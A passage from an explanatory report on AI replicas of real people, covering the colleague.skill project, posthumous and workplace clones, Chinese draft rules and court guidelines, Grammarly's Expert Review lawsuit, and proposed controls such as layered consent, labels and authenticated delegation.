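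A bank that used its customers' twins to approve loans as well as write offers would take on much stricter duties, even if the models stayed the same. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, a category that does not include choosing the wording of a credit card offer or the shares for a fund. High-risk systems must meet requirements for record-keeping and human oversight, which lawmakers have postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

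## Workers turned into agent skills: the COLLEAGUE.SKILL project

The bank made its twins from records it already held about its customers. Employers often hold far richer records about their staff, including years of chat messages, emails and comments on colleagues' work. In late March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill, an open-source program that turns such records into an agent skill. Zhou wrote it in under four hours. Qu and Han write in *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* that the aim was to preserve the team's shared knowledge. But many young office workers in China saw the program as a way for employers to dismiss them and keep their abilities.

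### The folder an agent reads

An agent skill's main file is a text file named SKILL.md. The agent first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the full instructions when it needs them for a task. Since Anthropic introduced the format in late 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI developers have adopted it, according to The World of Chinese (2026). An employer can therefore change its AI supplier and keep the skills.

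Chinese commentators call the process "distillation", which can mislead because in machine learning the term usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one. With colleague.skill, an existing language model reads a person's records and writes instructions, without changing any model's weights.

### One review rule in the pipeline

Wen, an invented engineer at a payments company, checks colleagues' code before it goes live. She rejects any new public endpoint (an address where outside programs can send requests) unless it limits how many requests each user can send per minute. She makes an exception for endpoints that only the company's nightly job can reach, but has never written that down.

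When Wen resigns, her manager gives colleague.skill her job title and her records. The program can import messages from workplace apps such as Feishu, DingTalk and Slack, as well as emails, PDFs and screenshots. Three items bear on her rule:

- a review comment: "No rate limit. Can't merge this."
- a chat message: "Names can wait. Login checks and rate limits first."
- a note about an afternoon when one customer's faulty script flooded the system and payments stopped

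Zhou and colleagues describe the input as a short profile p, a source scope c, which says what kind of material the skill may draw on, and the materials themselves, D = {d₁, …, dₙ}. From these the program produces a package

S = (A, M, L)

| Symbol | Meaning | In Wen's package |
|---|---|---|
| A | The generated files | Her review rules and her way of writing comments |
| M | Machine-readable metadata and installation information | The skill's name, where it came from and which agents can run it |
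| L | Lifecycle state: version, update time, number of corrections and rollback history | Version 1, with no corrections |

The program analyses the records twice. The first analysis extracts capability, meaning working methods, standards and rules of thumb, and saves it in a file called work.md. Wen's file might say "Reject new public endpoints that have no rate limit. Check this before naming." The second extracts behaviour, such as how she phrases things and when she pushes back, and saves it in persona.md. An entry there might be "Keeps comments short. Does not soften refusals."

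SKILL.md combines the work rules and the behaviour, but the program also writes a separate version of each. A team that only wants to catch missing rate limits can load the work rules without the instructions to imitate Wen's bluntness.

A week later, someone submits an endpoint that only the nightly job can reach, and the skill rejects it. A colleague who remembers how Wen worked types, "She would let this through, because nothing outside can reach it." Because the correction concerns her work, the program writes a patch for work.md. It then archives version 1, applies the patch, raises the version number and regenerates the other files. The team can return to version 1 at any time. For a complaint about tone, the program would instead save a record of the scene, the wrong response and the correct one.

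A patch with the same heading as an existing section replaces the whole section. For example, a patch under "Rate limits" that contained only an exception to the existing rule would delete that rule.

A more serious problem is that the person typing the correction may be mistaken or self-interested. A manager with a deadline could type, "She would allow it for important customers", even though Wen never would have. Zhou and colleagues concede that corrections can introduce the editor's bias and make disputed evidence look more settled than it is. Rolling back would undo the manager's change, but someone would first have to know it was false, and Wen, who would know best, has left the company.

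### Thousands of stars and no test of fidelity

By 28 May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub. Its public gallery listed 215 skills, 55 "meta-skills" and 165 contributors, and the listed skills together had more than 100,000 stars. Stars measure attention, since giving one takes a single click. Zhou and colleagues use the gallery's star total only as evidence that the skills have spread.

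The COLLEAGUE.SKILL paper reports no test of whether a skill matches its source person or improves anyone's work, and it claims neither. It suggests that researchers check whether a skill based on a colleague catches the same problems in code as the colleague would.

Such a test would be easy to get wrong, because limiting requests is standard advice and a current model would probably ask for a rate limit without having seen Wen's records. Kassis ran into the same difficulty when an agent with no skill loaded found nearly all the planted problems. A better test would hold back Wen's last 50 reviews and give the code she reviewed to three agents, one with her skill, one with another engineer's skill and one with none. The informative cases would be those where Wen had disagreed with other reviewers. If all three agents matched her equally often, her skill would contain little more than ordinary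 good practice.

### Jokes, spin-offs and a tool for hiding expertise

One Chinese user, quoted in City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't*, wrote, "It's my former colleague's badge welded directly to the server." Other programmers applied the idea to bosses, academic supervisors and former partners. One person joked about uploading 20 gigabytes of screenshots to the ex-partner version and getting the reply that "she never loved me".

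Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a legal background, found the original project disturbing. In Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, she objects to a company turning people into skill files, taking their jobs and keeping the files working "forever without compensation". According to the same article, employees who write the most detailed weekly reports become the easiest to replace.

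Within days Deng had built "anti-distillation skill", a tool for employees whose managers tell them to hand over material for AI training. It saves a document's real content in a private backup and replaces the important parts with what Luo, Tang and Han call "correct but useless nonsense" in *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*. Wen's rule might become "Endpoints should meet the relevant security and performance requirements", which is true but too vague for a reviewer to use as a reason to reject anything. Luo and colleagues report that the tool drew more than 4 million views in four days.

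It would not have protected Wen, because it works only on documents that an employee still controls, and her comments and messages were already on the company's servers. It could also harm people other than the employer, such as the colleague who takes over Wen's job and needs honest notes. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, is more moderate. It helps workers identify the judgement that is hardest to replace, so that they can keep it while handing over standard procedures.

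### A college adviser copied after his death

Zhang Xuefeng was one of China's best-known advisers on university admissions. Shortly after he died in 2026, a project called Zhang Xuefeng.skill appeared on GitHub. Its creator claimed to have extracted Zhang's way of thinking and talking from books, interviews and other public material, so that an agent could answer students' questions as he would. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) describes the debate that followed over whether the project was a memorial or appropriation.

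Zhang left a much larger public record than Wen, so users can compare the skill's answers with what he published. But advice about degrees goes out of date. If employers stop hiring graduates of a course he recommended, Zhang cannot revise his advice, and the skill may keep recommending the course in his style. A student who trusted that recommendation could lose several years.

Zhou and colleagues' program has a setting for public figures that favours the person's own writing and long interviews. It also scans the finished skill for source links and stated limitations, though the researchers note that these checks cannot certify that the content is true. They also do not want such a skill to present itself as the actual person.

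### Former employees' records in digital workers

Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (April 2026) reported that a gaming and media company in Shandong province had built an AI avatar to do a former employee's job, using his chat logs, documents and decision-making habits.

Luo and colleagues describe a video editor, under the pseudonym Li Yao, who had recorded voice-overs for her employer. Nearly a year after she resigned, former co-workers told her that new ads still featured her voice, and she realised the company had cloned it. She now spends evenings scrolling through short videos, saving evidence and reporting what she finds. When a platform deletes one ad, a new version soon replaces it.

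Li's former colleagues recognised her voice, but Wen would probably have no such clue, because her skill runs inside a system she can no longer enter and "rejected, no rate limit" could have come from anyone. Yu Zehui, a lawyer in Beijing, told Luo and colleagues that many companies will not admit to using a particular employee's data. Yu said it is equally hard to prove that a layoff was related to that use.

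Copying a team raises fewer of these problems than copying a person. An engineer at a cloud company in Seattle said their team had put its shared security rules into skills that check new code, without distilling anyone in particular. Combining several reviewers' rules may also remove some individual quirks, as averaging did for Goldberg's clinicians. However, any one engineer would find it harder to claim a share of the benefit.

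### Replicas during leave and retirement at Bloor Research

Bloor Research, a technology consultancy, uses replicas of its staff in a friendlier way. Its chief analyst, Richard Skellett, spent three years developing "Digital Richard", a replica of himself, from his meetings, calls, documents and presentations. Colleagues can ask it about work but cannot open its sections on his family and personal administration. All 50 staff now have replicas, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which cites the BBC. One employee retired gradually while his replica took over part of his work. When another went on maternity leave, the firm used her replica instead of hiring a temporary replacement.

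Unlike Wen, these employees were still in contact with the firm. The retiring man could correct a bad answer, and the woman on leave had a job to return to. Skellett also thinks people should own their replicas and charge for their use. Bloor Research (2026) promotes the idea with the slogan "No training someone else's AI", and its *You are a company* (2026) presents the replica as a second source of income from a person's knowledge while they do something else.

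It is less certain how freely the staff agreed. Skellett says a digital double is no longer optional for anyone who wants to work effectively, and an employee who hears this from a senior colleague may find it hard to refuse. A replica also suits phased retirement better than a sudden departure, so Bloor's experience may not carry over to layoffs.

### Who may own, use and profit from a worker's replica

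Josh Bersin, whose consulting firm also gave replicas to about 50 people, disagrees with Skellett and says that the intellectual property usually belongs to the employer. Employers have good arguments for this. Wen's employer paid her to review code, and the comments she wrote were part of the job. It may also have taught her much of what she knows. She learned her rule after a faulty script crashed the company's system, and the company bore the loss. If she took the skill to a competitor, she could take confidential details of the payment system with her.

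Workers can reply that a salary pays for the reviews they write, not for the ability to produce such reviews forever. Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, told The World of Chinese that tacit knowledge, which people develop through practice and rarely write down, should in principle belong to the workers. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a person should be the moral and legal owner of their AI twin, because the twin comes from their personal data and is an intimate extension of them.

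Giving either Wen or the company full ownership of a skill like hers looks hard to defend. The nightly-job exception depends on the company's own system, her habit of checking security before names would be useful anywhere, and her clipped manner is hers alone. Because the files are separate, the company could, as a compromise, keep the work rules and delete the behaviour file, while Wen gets a copy with the confidential details removed. But the language model sorts the material by topic, not by who has a claim to it, so someone would still have to go through work.md line by line.

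A company that owned such a file could still face limits on how it used it. Yu told Luo and colleagues that a contract giving "work products" to the company does not automatically let it use an employee's personal information for AI training indefinitely. Chinese law also lets employers handle staff data only when necessary to manage staff, such as to run the payroll, and lawyers disagree about whether a clone of someone who has left could qualify. Bratt, an employment lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises employers to specify in the employment contract who owns a clone and how it may be used after the employee leaves. Even The Josh Bersin Company has publicly asked who owns the twin that a senior employee leaves behind.

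Wang Tianyu, a labour-law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes "data dividends", which would give workers part of the value their skills create. He argues that each copy makes the company's data more valuable and may make the worker less employable. Bersin says bonuses at his firm have gone up, but it hires only one or two people a year while growing by about 30%, so the gains may go to people who already work there.

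A fair dividend would be hard to calculate. Suppose an ordinary language model catches 90 of every 100 problems in new code, and Wen's skill raises this to 93. The company could argue that it owes her a share of the value of only the three extra problems caught. Nobody has measured this difference for colleague.skill.

### Who answers for its mistakes

If Wen's skill approves an endpoint that leaks customers' card numbers, the company should be responsible, because she did not approve the code and could not see or correct the skill after leaving. Bratt likewise expects employers to remain responsible under employment law for decisions made in their workplaces, even if a digital twin contributed to them.

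The answer is less clear while the source person still works there. Jean-Pierre van Zyl, another employment lawyer, expects the law to develop through cases such as one where an employer disciplines an employee for something their AI twin did. It would seem fair to blame an employee who had set the twin's limits and ignored its errors, but not one who had no power to switch it off.

Even if Wen had no legal liability, former colleagues might blame her for the leak. Qian and Yu point out that people tend to treat a skill's output as the source person's own judgement. Taking her name off the skill would protect her reputation but make it harder for her to show that she had earned a dividend.

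### China's draft rules on virtual humans

On 3 April 2026, just after colleague.skill appeared, China's internet regulator published draft rules on "digital virtual humans". The public could comment until 6 May, according to Tang's *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the regulator as still processing the comments. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the draft is not yet binding.

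It would require service providers to obtain personal information lawfully, label AI-generated content, keep logs, handle complaints and shut down any virtual human that poses a serious risk. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) would do little to deter a large company, and it would apply only to violations that endanger people's lives or health and cause harm.

The draft would almost certainly not cover Wen's skill, which is a folder of text and has no appearance. In the translation on the legal site Mondaq, a digital virtual human is a virtual image "simulating human appearance, and possessing characteristics such as voice, behavior, interaction capabilities, or personality". The "or" applies only to the list of characteristics, so a personality without an appearance is not enough. The Chinese wording, which 黄 reproduces in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, has the same structure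 and uses a word for outward looks. Qian and Yu cite the draft as a sign that regulators are starting to divide up responsibility for AI systems, but as written it would not cover the text-based skills they are worried about. If the company gave Wen's skill an animated human face, the draft would probably apply.

A separate set of Chinese rules on human-like AI has been in force since 15 July 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) explains that they focus on services that offer sustained emotional interaction. They might well cover a public app for chatting with a copy of one's former partner, but they would not cover an agent that reviews code.

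### The Supreme People's Court guidelines

China's highest court issued guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the guidelines tell lower courts how to apply existing laws and do not create new ones. According to the summary in Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), they forbid "recognizable digital replicas" of people without their consent, which seems to cover Wen's skill.

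The text of Article 4 is narrower. According to the Chinese version in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, it covers someone who uses AI to process a person's name, likeness or similar features, generates a "virtual digital image" that identifies the person, and uses or publishes it without consent. It separately covers synthetic speech that people can recognise as a particular person's voice.

A skill called "Wen" uses her name and could identify her to colleagues, but it is doubtful whether text counts as a virtual digital image. The Chinese word for image here, *xingxiang*, can also mean the impression a person makes, so a court could read it broadly. The article's examples of face-swapping and voice-cloning point to the narrower reading.

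| Replica made without consent | April 2026 draft | Article 4 of the court's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with no name | Outside | Almost certainly outside |
| Text only, under the person's name | Outside | Doubtful |
| Cloned voice, with no face | Probably outside | Covered if people can recognise the voice |
| Recognisable face | Covered once the rules are final, if the definition stays the same | Covered |

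Li Yao therefore has a much stronger case than Wen. Wen could still rely on the laws behind the guidelines. Wang thinks the Civil Code may protect even a linguistic style if the public can recognise a specific person in it. That could help the family of someone as famous as Zhang, but few members of the public would recognise an engineer from her review comments.

The guidelines give Zhang's close relatives a claim if someone makes or uses his virtual digital image without permission and damages his name, likeness or reputation. Again, it is unclear whether a text-only skill counts as an "image". But the Civil Code itself protects a dead person's name and reputation, so his relatives might have a case if the skill gave students terrible advice under his name.

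Article 6 generally lets developers train AI on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused or the use would significantly affect them. Zhang's interviews were public, but Wen's work messages were not. It is unclear whether the article applies to either of them, because colleague.skill does not train a model. The ordinary law on personal information still governs what Wen's employer does with her messages, and it is probably her best argument.

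In most AI disputes, the guidelines leave the burden of proving fault on the person suing, but the personal information law reverses this, so the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. Wen would still have to show that the company had used her messages and that this had harmed her, and much of the evidence would be on its servers. According to Mondaq's summary, the court may draw a conclusion against a party that holds key electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it. This rule could help Wen, but the summary lists it among points for intellectual property disputes, so its value to a former employee is uncertain. She would also first need enough evidence to bring a case.

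A careful employer could make even that unlikely by deleting Wen's name and persona.md and keeping only work.md, which holds the part of her work the company most wanted. The agent would then stop sounding like her, and she would no longer have a claim under rules about faces, voices and names.

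## Grammarly's Expert Review and experts' names used without consent

Wen's employer could avoid some legal claims by taking her name off her skill. The writing assistant Grammarly instead put the names of real writers and academics, apparently hundreds of them, on advice from a language model. It launched this feature, Expert Review, in August 2025 as part of a $12-a-month subscription. None of the experts seems to have agreed to this, and many learned of it only when journalists wrote about it in March 2026.

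### What users saw

One of the experts was Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who writes about technology and privacy. Her legal complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes how the feature worked. A user who submitted a draft first saw messages that Grammarly was reading the text and finding experts, followed by a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared under her name beside particular passages. If the user clicked on a comment, Grammarly gave a longer explanation, described the suggestion as "inspired" by the expert, and offered to insert sample text.

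In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton reported finding the fuller disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page, where Grammarly wrote that naming experts did "not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement". A user could therefore read a comment under Angwin's name and act on it without seeing either the word "inspired" or the disclaimer. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, objected that the names also had check marks beside them, which made them look official.

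Grammarly's parent company, which renamed itself Superhuman in October 2025, had software pick the experts instead of letting users choose. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the names "came right from the popular LLMs", according to The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*. He compared the feature to asking a chatbot who would be most useful to review a text, then asking it for feedback based on those people's most interesting works.

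If that is accurate, Expert Review was a very limited replica. Angwin alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work, but it is unclear whether the software retrieved any of her writing or relied on what the model had learned about her in training. Kassis's tests with well-known experts showed that relying on what a model learned in training is risky.

### Who was named and why the opt-out failed

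The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In response to Newton's drafts, Expert Review also named some of the technology industry's best-known critics, such as Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. Several of the experts were dead. Hiltzik's *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors* mentions the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, and William Strunk Jr., the original author of *The Elements of Style*, who died in 1946.

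After the first critical articles, Superhuman offered to remove any expert who emailed it. But it had not published a list of the experts, so people could not easily find out whether they were included. The Verge had found Newton's name in the feature, but he could not get it to appear in his own tests. The Verge had also found the name of Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic. According to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, she pasted in her own articles and fake ones written by a chatbot, but the software kept suggesting other writers. When Hiltzik asked Grammarly whether it had used his name, he got only a general answer about where the data came from.

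Some record of the names may exist. In the notes to *Grand Theft Grammarly*, an episode with Angwin and her lawyer, the podcast Computer Says Maybe invites people to have their names searched in the list of experts. A public list would have helped living experts opt out, but not Sagan, who is dead. Experts would also still have had to stop a use that Superhuman had never asked them to permit.

On 11 March 2026 Mehrotra announced that the company was disabling the feature, and Angwin sued the same day. Superhuman told Times Higher Education that its announcement came before the lawsuit (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, 2026).

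### Bad advice under a good name

Angwin thought the advice Grammarly gave in her name was terrible. She called one suggested sentence, which began "Could Meta be quietly leveraging this intimate information to refine ad targeting", clunky and oddly unspecific. She said the edits were "making the sentences worse, more complex", according to Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature*. Patel's replica recommended "adding emotional or stakes-based words" to headlines. He replied that he had never said anything like that in more than 15 years as an editor.

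Newton never saw the advice under his own name, but he saw advice attributed to two other journalists. John Carreyrou's replica suggested opening an article with sensory details, which Newton found reasonable but bland. Kara Swisher's replica suggested a digression of doubtful value, which Newton said was nothing like the blunt, funny suggestions Swisher often gives him.

These few examples come from people who were angry with the company, and nobody seems to have tested the feature systematically. Angwin's replica might well do badly in a blind comparison with her own edits, because comments like "Sharpen the opening" would suit almost any draft.

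A poor copy can harm both the user and the person it imitates. Angwin's complaint gives the example of a student who follows the replica's advice, gets a bad grade and blames her. Singer could correct his chatbot's draft answers, but Angwin did not know her replica existed, so she could not correct it or tell the student that the advice was not hers.

Angwin also told Hiltzik that the feature threatened her ability to earn a living. It could do so even though she thought its edits were poor, because customers pay for a subscription before they see the edits. Her name could attract someone who might have hired her, and the poor advice could then put that person off her work. The damage may have been small, because Mehrotra said very few people used the feature.

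### Angwin's lawsuit against Superhuman

Angwin sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, where Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. Her main claims rest on the right of publicity, a legal right to control commercial use of one's name, image or other marks of identity:

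- California's common law, made by judges, forbids taking someone's identity for commercial gain. Angwin has to show that Superhuman used her identity to its advantage, without her consent, and that this injured her.
- Section 3344 of California's Civil Code forbids knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to sell them, without prior consent.
- Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent.

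She claims unjust enrichment as an alternative, arguing that Superhuman should not keep money it earned unfairly at the experts' expense. She asks the court to declare that the company broke the law, forbid further violations, and order it to pay damages and hand over the profits.

Angwin has not asked for a specific sum. The $5 million often mentioned in news reports comes from one of her two grounds for suing in federal court, which covers class actions with more than $5 million at stake. California's statute sets minimum damages of $750 per person, so about 6,700 people would have to qualify for the minimum damages alone to total $5 million. Her lawyer told Hiltzik that more than 100 writers had asked to join and that the total might be in the thousands. A large award might therefore depend on Superhuman's profits. But Expert Review was one of about a dozen tools in the paid product, and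 the two sides would probably disagree about how much of the revenue came from the experts' names.

Superhuman denies the claims. Wilkins's *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People Without Their Consent* describes an interview with Patel in which Mehrotra gave the company's position. He argued that a company that uses someone's ideas should credit them, which requires using their name, and that calling this impersonation was "quite a big stretch".

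His argument is more convincing for some suggestions than for others. Grammarly linked Carreyrou's advice about sensory details to his book *Bad Blood*, which resembles an ordinary credit if the book does open scenes with such details. But a credit normally refers to something the person has said or done. As Patel told Mehrotra, "You just made something up and put my name on it." The defence also doesn't address the main claims, which require Angwin to show that the company used her name or identity commercially without permission, not that it impersonated her.

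Superhuman may have better arguments. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, explains that New York's statute generally does not cover references to real people in news, commentary or satire, and that California protects uses that add significant creative elements of their own. Names on a paid editing tool do not fit easily into either exception. Schneider also points out that most courts apply the law of the state where the person whose name is used lives. This could defeat Angwin's California claims because she lives in New York, though she argues that Superhuman built and ran the feature mainly from its California headquarters. Her New York claim avoids this problem and looks like her strongest.

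No ruling on the claims is known as of early December 2026. The closest precedent is from the same court, where two voice actors sued the AI company Lovo for selling clones of their voices. In July 2025, Judge Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, allowed the right of publicity and breach of contract claims to continue but dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). This helps Angwin, but it was an early decision about whether the claims were legally possible and did not find Lovo liable.

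### What copyright and the newer laws cover

Angwin did not sue for copyright infringement. Copyright protects a writer's particular words, but not the ideas, working methods or judgement behind them. If Grammarly had inserted a paragraph from one of her books into a user's draft, she might have had a copyright claim. A suggestion such as "Sharpen the opening" copies none of her wording, even if a model learned from her articles when to make it. Hiltzik notes that American courts have not settled the separate question of whether a company may copy those articles to train a model.

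The newer laws on digital replicas mostly protect how a person looks or sounds:

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 was the first state law to protect people against AI voice clones, according to Schneider.
- California amended section 3344 with effect from January 2026. Schneider describes the amendment as extending "voice" and "likeness" to AI-generated copies and making it possible to get a court order against them.
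- New York's amendment of December 2025 covers digital replicas of dead performers and requires advertisers to disclose synthetic ones.
- The NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on voice and visual likeness, is not known to have become law.
- Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give people control over realistic AI imitations of their face, body and voice.

Expert Review used no faces or voices, so these additions would do little for Angwin, whose case depends on the older protection for names. In an essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), she calls for a federal right of publicity because state laws differ so much, with some covering only advertising and some only celebrities. She considers the NO FAKES Act too narrow.

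European data protection law may be more useful against text-only replicas. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers almost any information about an identifiable living person and requires it to be accurate. An invented opinion attached to a real name would probably count as such information, but the regulation does not cover people who have died.

### One comment presented in four ways

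Grammarly also attributed to Angwin the comment "Clarify the 'so what' after each finding". Whether she could sue over it depends mainly on how the company presented it.

If Grammarly had shown the comment without Angwin's name or any other sign of her identity, neither copyright nor the right of publicity would cover it. A commenter on Language Log similarly argues that a company could sell software that enforces the rules in *The Elements of Style* without paying the authors' heirs, because nobody owns the rules. An unsigned comment could not damage Angwin's reputation, but software that had learned from her work could still compete with her, and she would get no credit. Newton considers this invisible use the bigger problem.

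If Grammarly had left out her name but described the adviser as a former editor-in-chief of The Markup who wrote a bestseller about surveillance, many readers would still have known who it was. New York's statute would probably not have applied, because it lists names, images and voices but not descriptions. The statute can protect an unnamed person whose voice is recognisable, as in the Lovo case, where the company had sold the actors' voices under invented names.

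California's common law is broader than section 3344. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement in which a robot in a wig and gown stood beside a game board like the one on her show. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but that the advertisement could still have appropriated her identity under common law. A description that clearly pointed to Angwin might also count as appropriating her identity.

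Her editing style alone probably would not identify her clearly enough, since many other editors also ask writers to explain the "so what". Schneider lists writing style and editorial perspective among the things a company could be sued for copying, but the best-known cases concern voices and images.

Grammarly used her name without her consent, which is the kind of case the right of publicity most clearly covers. A disclaimer may reduce confusion, but it is not the written consent that New York requires. The right is harder to apply when a user asks a general chatbot to edit a draft as Casey Newton would. Newton admits that the difference between this and Expert Review is narrower than he would like. But because the user supplied the name, it would be harder to show that the chatbot's maker had used it for trade. In Expert Review, Superhuman's software selected the names as part of a product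 the company was selling.

The same comment would normally be lawful if Angwin had consented to it. John Kaag, a philosophy professor, spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a chatbot made by the company Rebind, which uses his commentary word for word and credits him. Superhuman now plans to let experts build their own agents and keep 70% of the revenue. If those agents write new comments, experts may disagree with what appears under their names, even though they agreed to the use of those names.

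The agreement also has to cover the particular use. The actors in the Lovo case recorded their voices willingly but alleged that the company misled them about how it would use the recordings (Tushnet, 2025, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*).

The experts' consent would not improve the advice for the student who got a bad grade. That student might have a claim under consumer protection law if Grammarly's presentation was misleading, but Angwin's lawsuit seeks compensation only for the people whose names the company used.

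## What the cases share and which controls would have checked them

Like consent in Angwin's case, most controls on replicas stop one kind of failure and leave others in place.

| Case | What was copied | Consent | Evidence of fidelity | Authority given | Main failure or risk | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Ratings of patients | Unclear, reused data | Average correlation of 0.77 with the clinician | None | Repeats the clinician's bias | Nobody had to |
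| Survey respondents | Attitudes and choices | Yes | 69% to 73% of survey answers, far weaker on unfamiliar questions | None | Flattens differences between people | Nobody had to |
| Incapacitated patients | Treatment preferences | Planned, from patient or surrogate | About 70%, on hypothetical choices only | Advice to family and doctors | A wrong prediction that nobody can check | Surrogate and doctors, as proposed |
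| Singer and Musk | Moral and political views | Singer agreed, Musk owns Grok's maker | Informal comparisons for Singer, none for Grok | Answers to the public | Users misread whose view they get | Ghose and xAI changed the instructions |
| Executives | Voice, or judgement | Yes | None published | A scripted speech, or advice to staff | Late disclosure, impersonation | The company, to outsiders |
| Investors | Principles and past choices | Dalio agreed, others apparently not asked | Dalio's own estimates | From conversation to choosing shares | Advice the investor would reject | Fund managers, or the user |
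| Workers | Messages, documents, habits | Often none | None | Parts of the person's old job | Use without pay or control | Probably the employer |
| Expert Review | Names, on generic advice | None | A few experts' complaints | Advice to subscribers | Poor advice under real names | Superhuman, now in court |

Researchers measured fidelity carefully in the first three cases, where no real decision depended on the answer. People used the replicas in the other five cases at work, paid for them or invested through them, but no one has published a systematic test of any of these replicas against its source person.

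### Advice does most of the harm

None of these replicas is known to have spent money or signed a contract entirely on its own. Even at the Livermore fund, people placed the trades. The harm came mostly through people who believed or acted on a replica's answers, so a control that only restricts what software can do would have missed much of it.

Who the replica serves also matters. Singer, Allaire and Dalio wanted their replicas and could correct them, and a foolish answer would embarrass them. Wen's employer gains from her skill even if the replica misrepresents her, and she has no access to it. The bank's customers were in an even worse position, because the bank used their twins to sell them things.

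A replica can serve the person it copies and still fail everyone else. Sandström's apologetic double did exactly what he wanted, but the employees who phoned it learned nothing about what he thought.

### Five questions about a replica's power

Bonagiri and colleagues compare replicas along five axes, the "5A framework":

- Authority: what may the replica do for the person? Irene's might only suggest, or it might approve orders.
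- Autonomy: does it wait for a request, or start things itself?
- Access and control: who can inspect, correct, suspend or delete it, and who can see its output?
- Accountability: who answers for harm, and who can investigate it?
- Availability: who can get a useful replica, and who can refuse one without losing work or care?

Authority and autonomy together determine how far a replica can act as an agent. A replica with much autonomy and little authority keeps sending people suggestions they didn't ask for, while one with much authority and little autonomy can do a great deal, but only when somebody asks.

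The framework also bases control of a replica on the person's rights rather than on ownership. Wen would have the right to see her skill, correct it and limit its use.

Bonagiri and colleagues set ten requirements for high-risk replicas: layered consent, enforced limits on what a replica may be used for, tests of validity, audit logs, labels on actions taken by proxy, a way to contest outputs, retirement, independent review, protection for people who refuse, and limits on how many powerful replicas an institution can run. The last requirement is relevant to the 50 firms that all used Irene's replica, because a cap would also limit the damage from her bias.

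Their very broad definition of high risk includes any replica that can shape beliefs or choices, so it would cover both Peter Singer AI and a model that guides psychiatric care. Ten requirements are reasonable for the psychiatric model, but they could easily stop a philosopher's small free chatbot from existing. A better definition would depend on how much an affected person stands to lose and whether that person can get a second opinion.

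### Consent in layers, and labels

Layered consent replaces one signature with separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person, running simulations, intervening, acting on the person's behalf, sharing the model and using it for something new. Irene could let her replica draft emails but not send them. The deployer has to enforce these limits, for example by tagging each file with its permitted uses and having the software block any others.

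Superhuman did not ask for consent at all, so its mistake was clear without separating consent into layers. Layers of consent would have helped Li Yao, who agreed to record voice-overs but not to have her voice cloned, and Wen, who knew that her employer stored her messages but not that it would build a reviewer from them. They also reveal a problem with Allaire's agent, because the internal communications he gave it probably include other people's words, which his consent does not cover.

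Consent means less when refusing has serious consequences, as it may at Bloor, and nobody can ask Zhang for consent. Consent also doesn't make a replica accurate. Dalio agreed to everything, and his replica still recommended a portfolio whose allocations added up to 110%.

A label shows the recipient whether a message came from the person, the replica, or the person with the replica's help. If Sidhu had put one at the start of the earnings call, analysts would have known not to read anything into his tone. Grammarly showed its "inspired by" label only after a click, when the name had already influenced the user.

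Andersson and Elmqvist want a finer distinction, between a view the replica inferred and something the person wrote. "Irene turned down a similar order in March; the rest is inference" is more useful to the engineer than "Irene's replica advises against this".

Fraudsters do not label their fakes, so labels alone would not have helped Arup. Staff need a way to tell a genuine replica from a fake one.

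### Permission that a stranger can check

A supplier who receives "Approved, Irene's replica" has to know that the replica is genuine and that Irene allows it to approve orders. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to prove both by extending the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. It relies on tokens, small digital records that a computer can verify:

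1. Irene logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token stating who she is.
2. She registers the replica, which gets a token of its own describing the software and its limitations.
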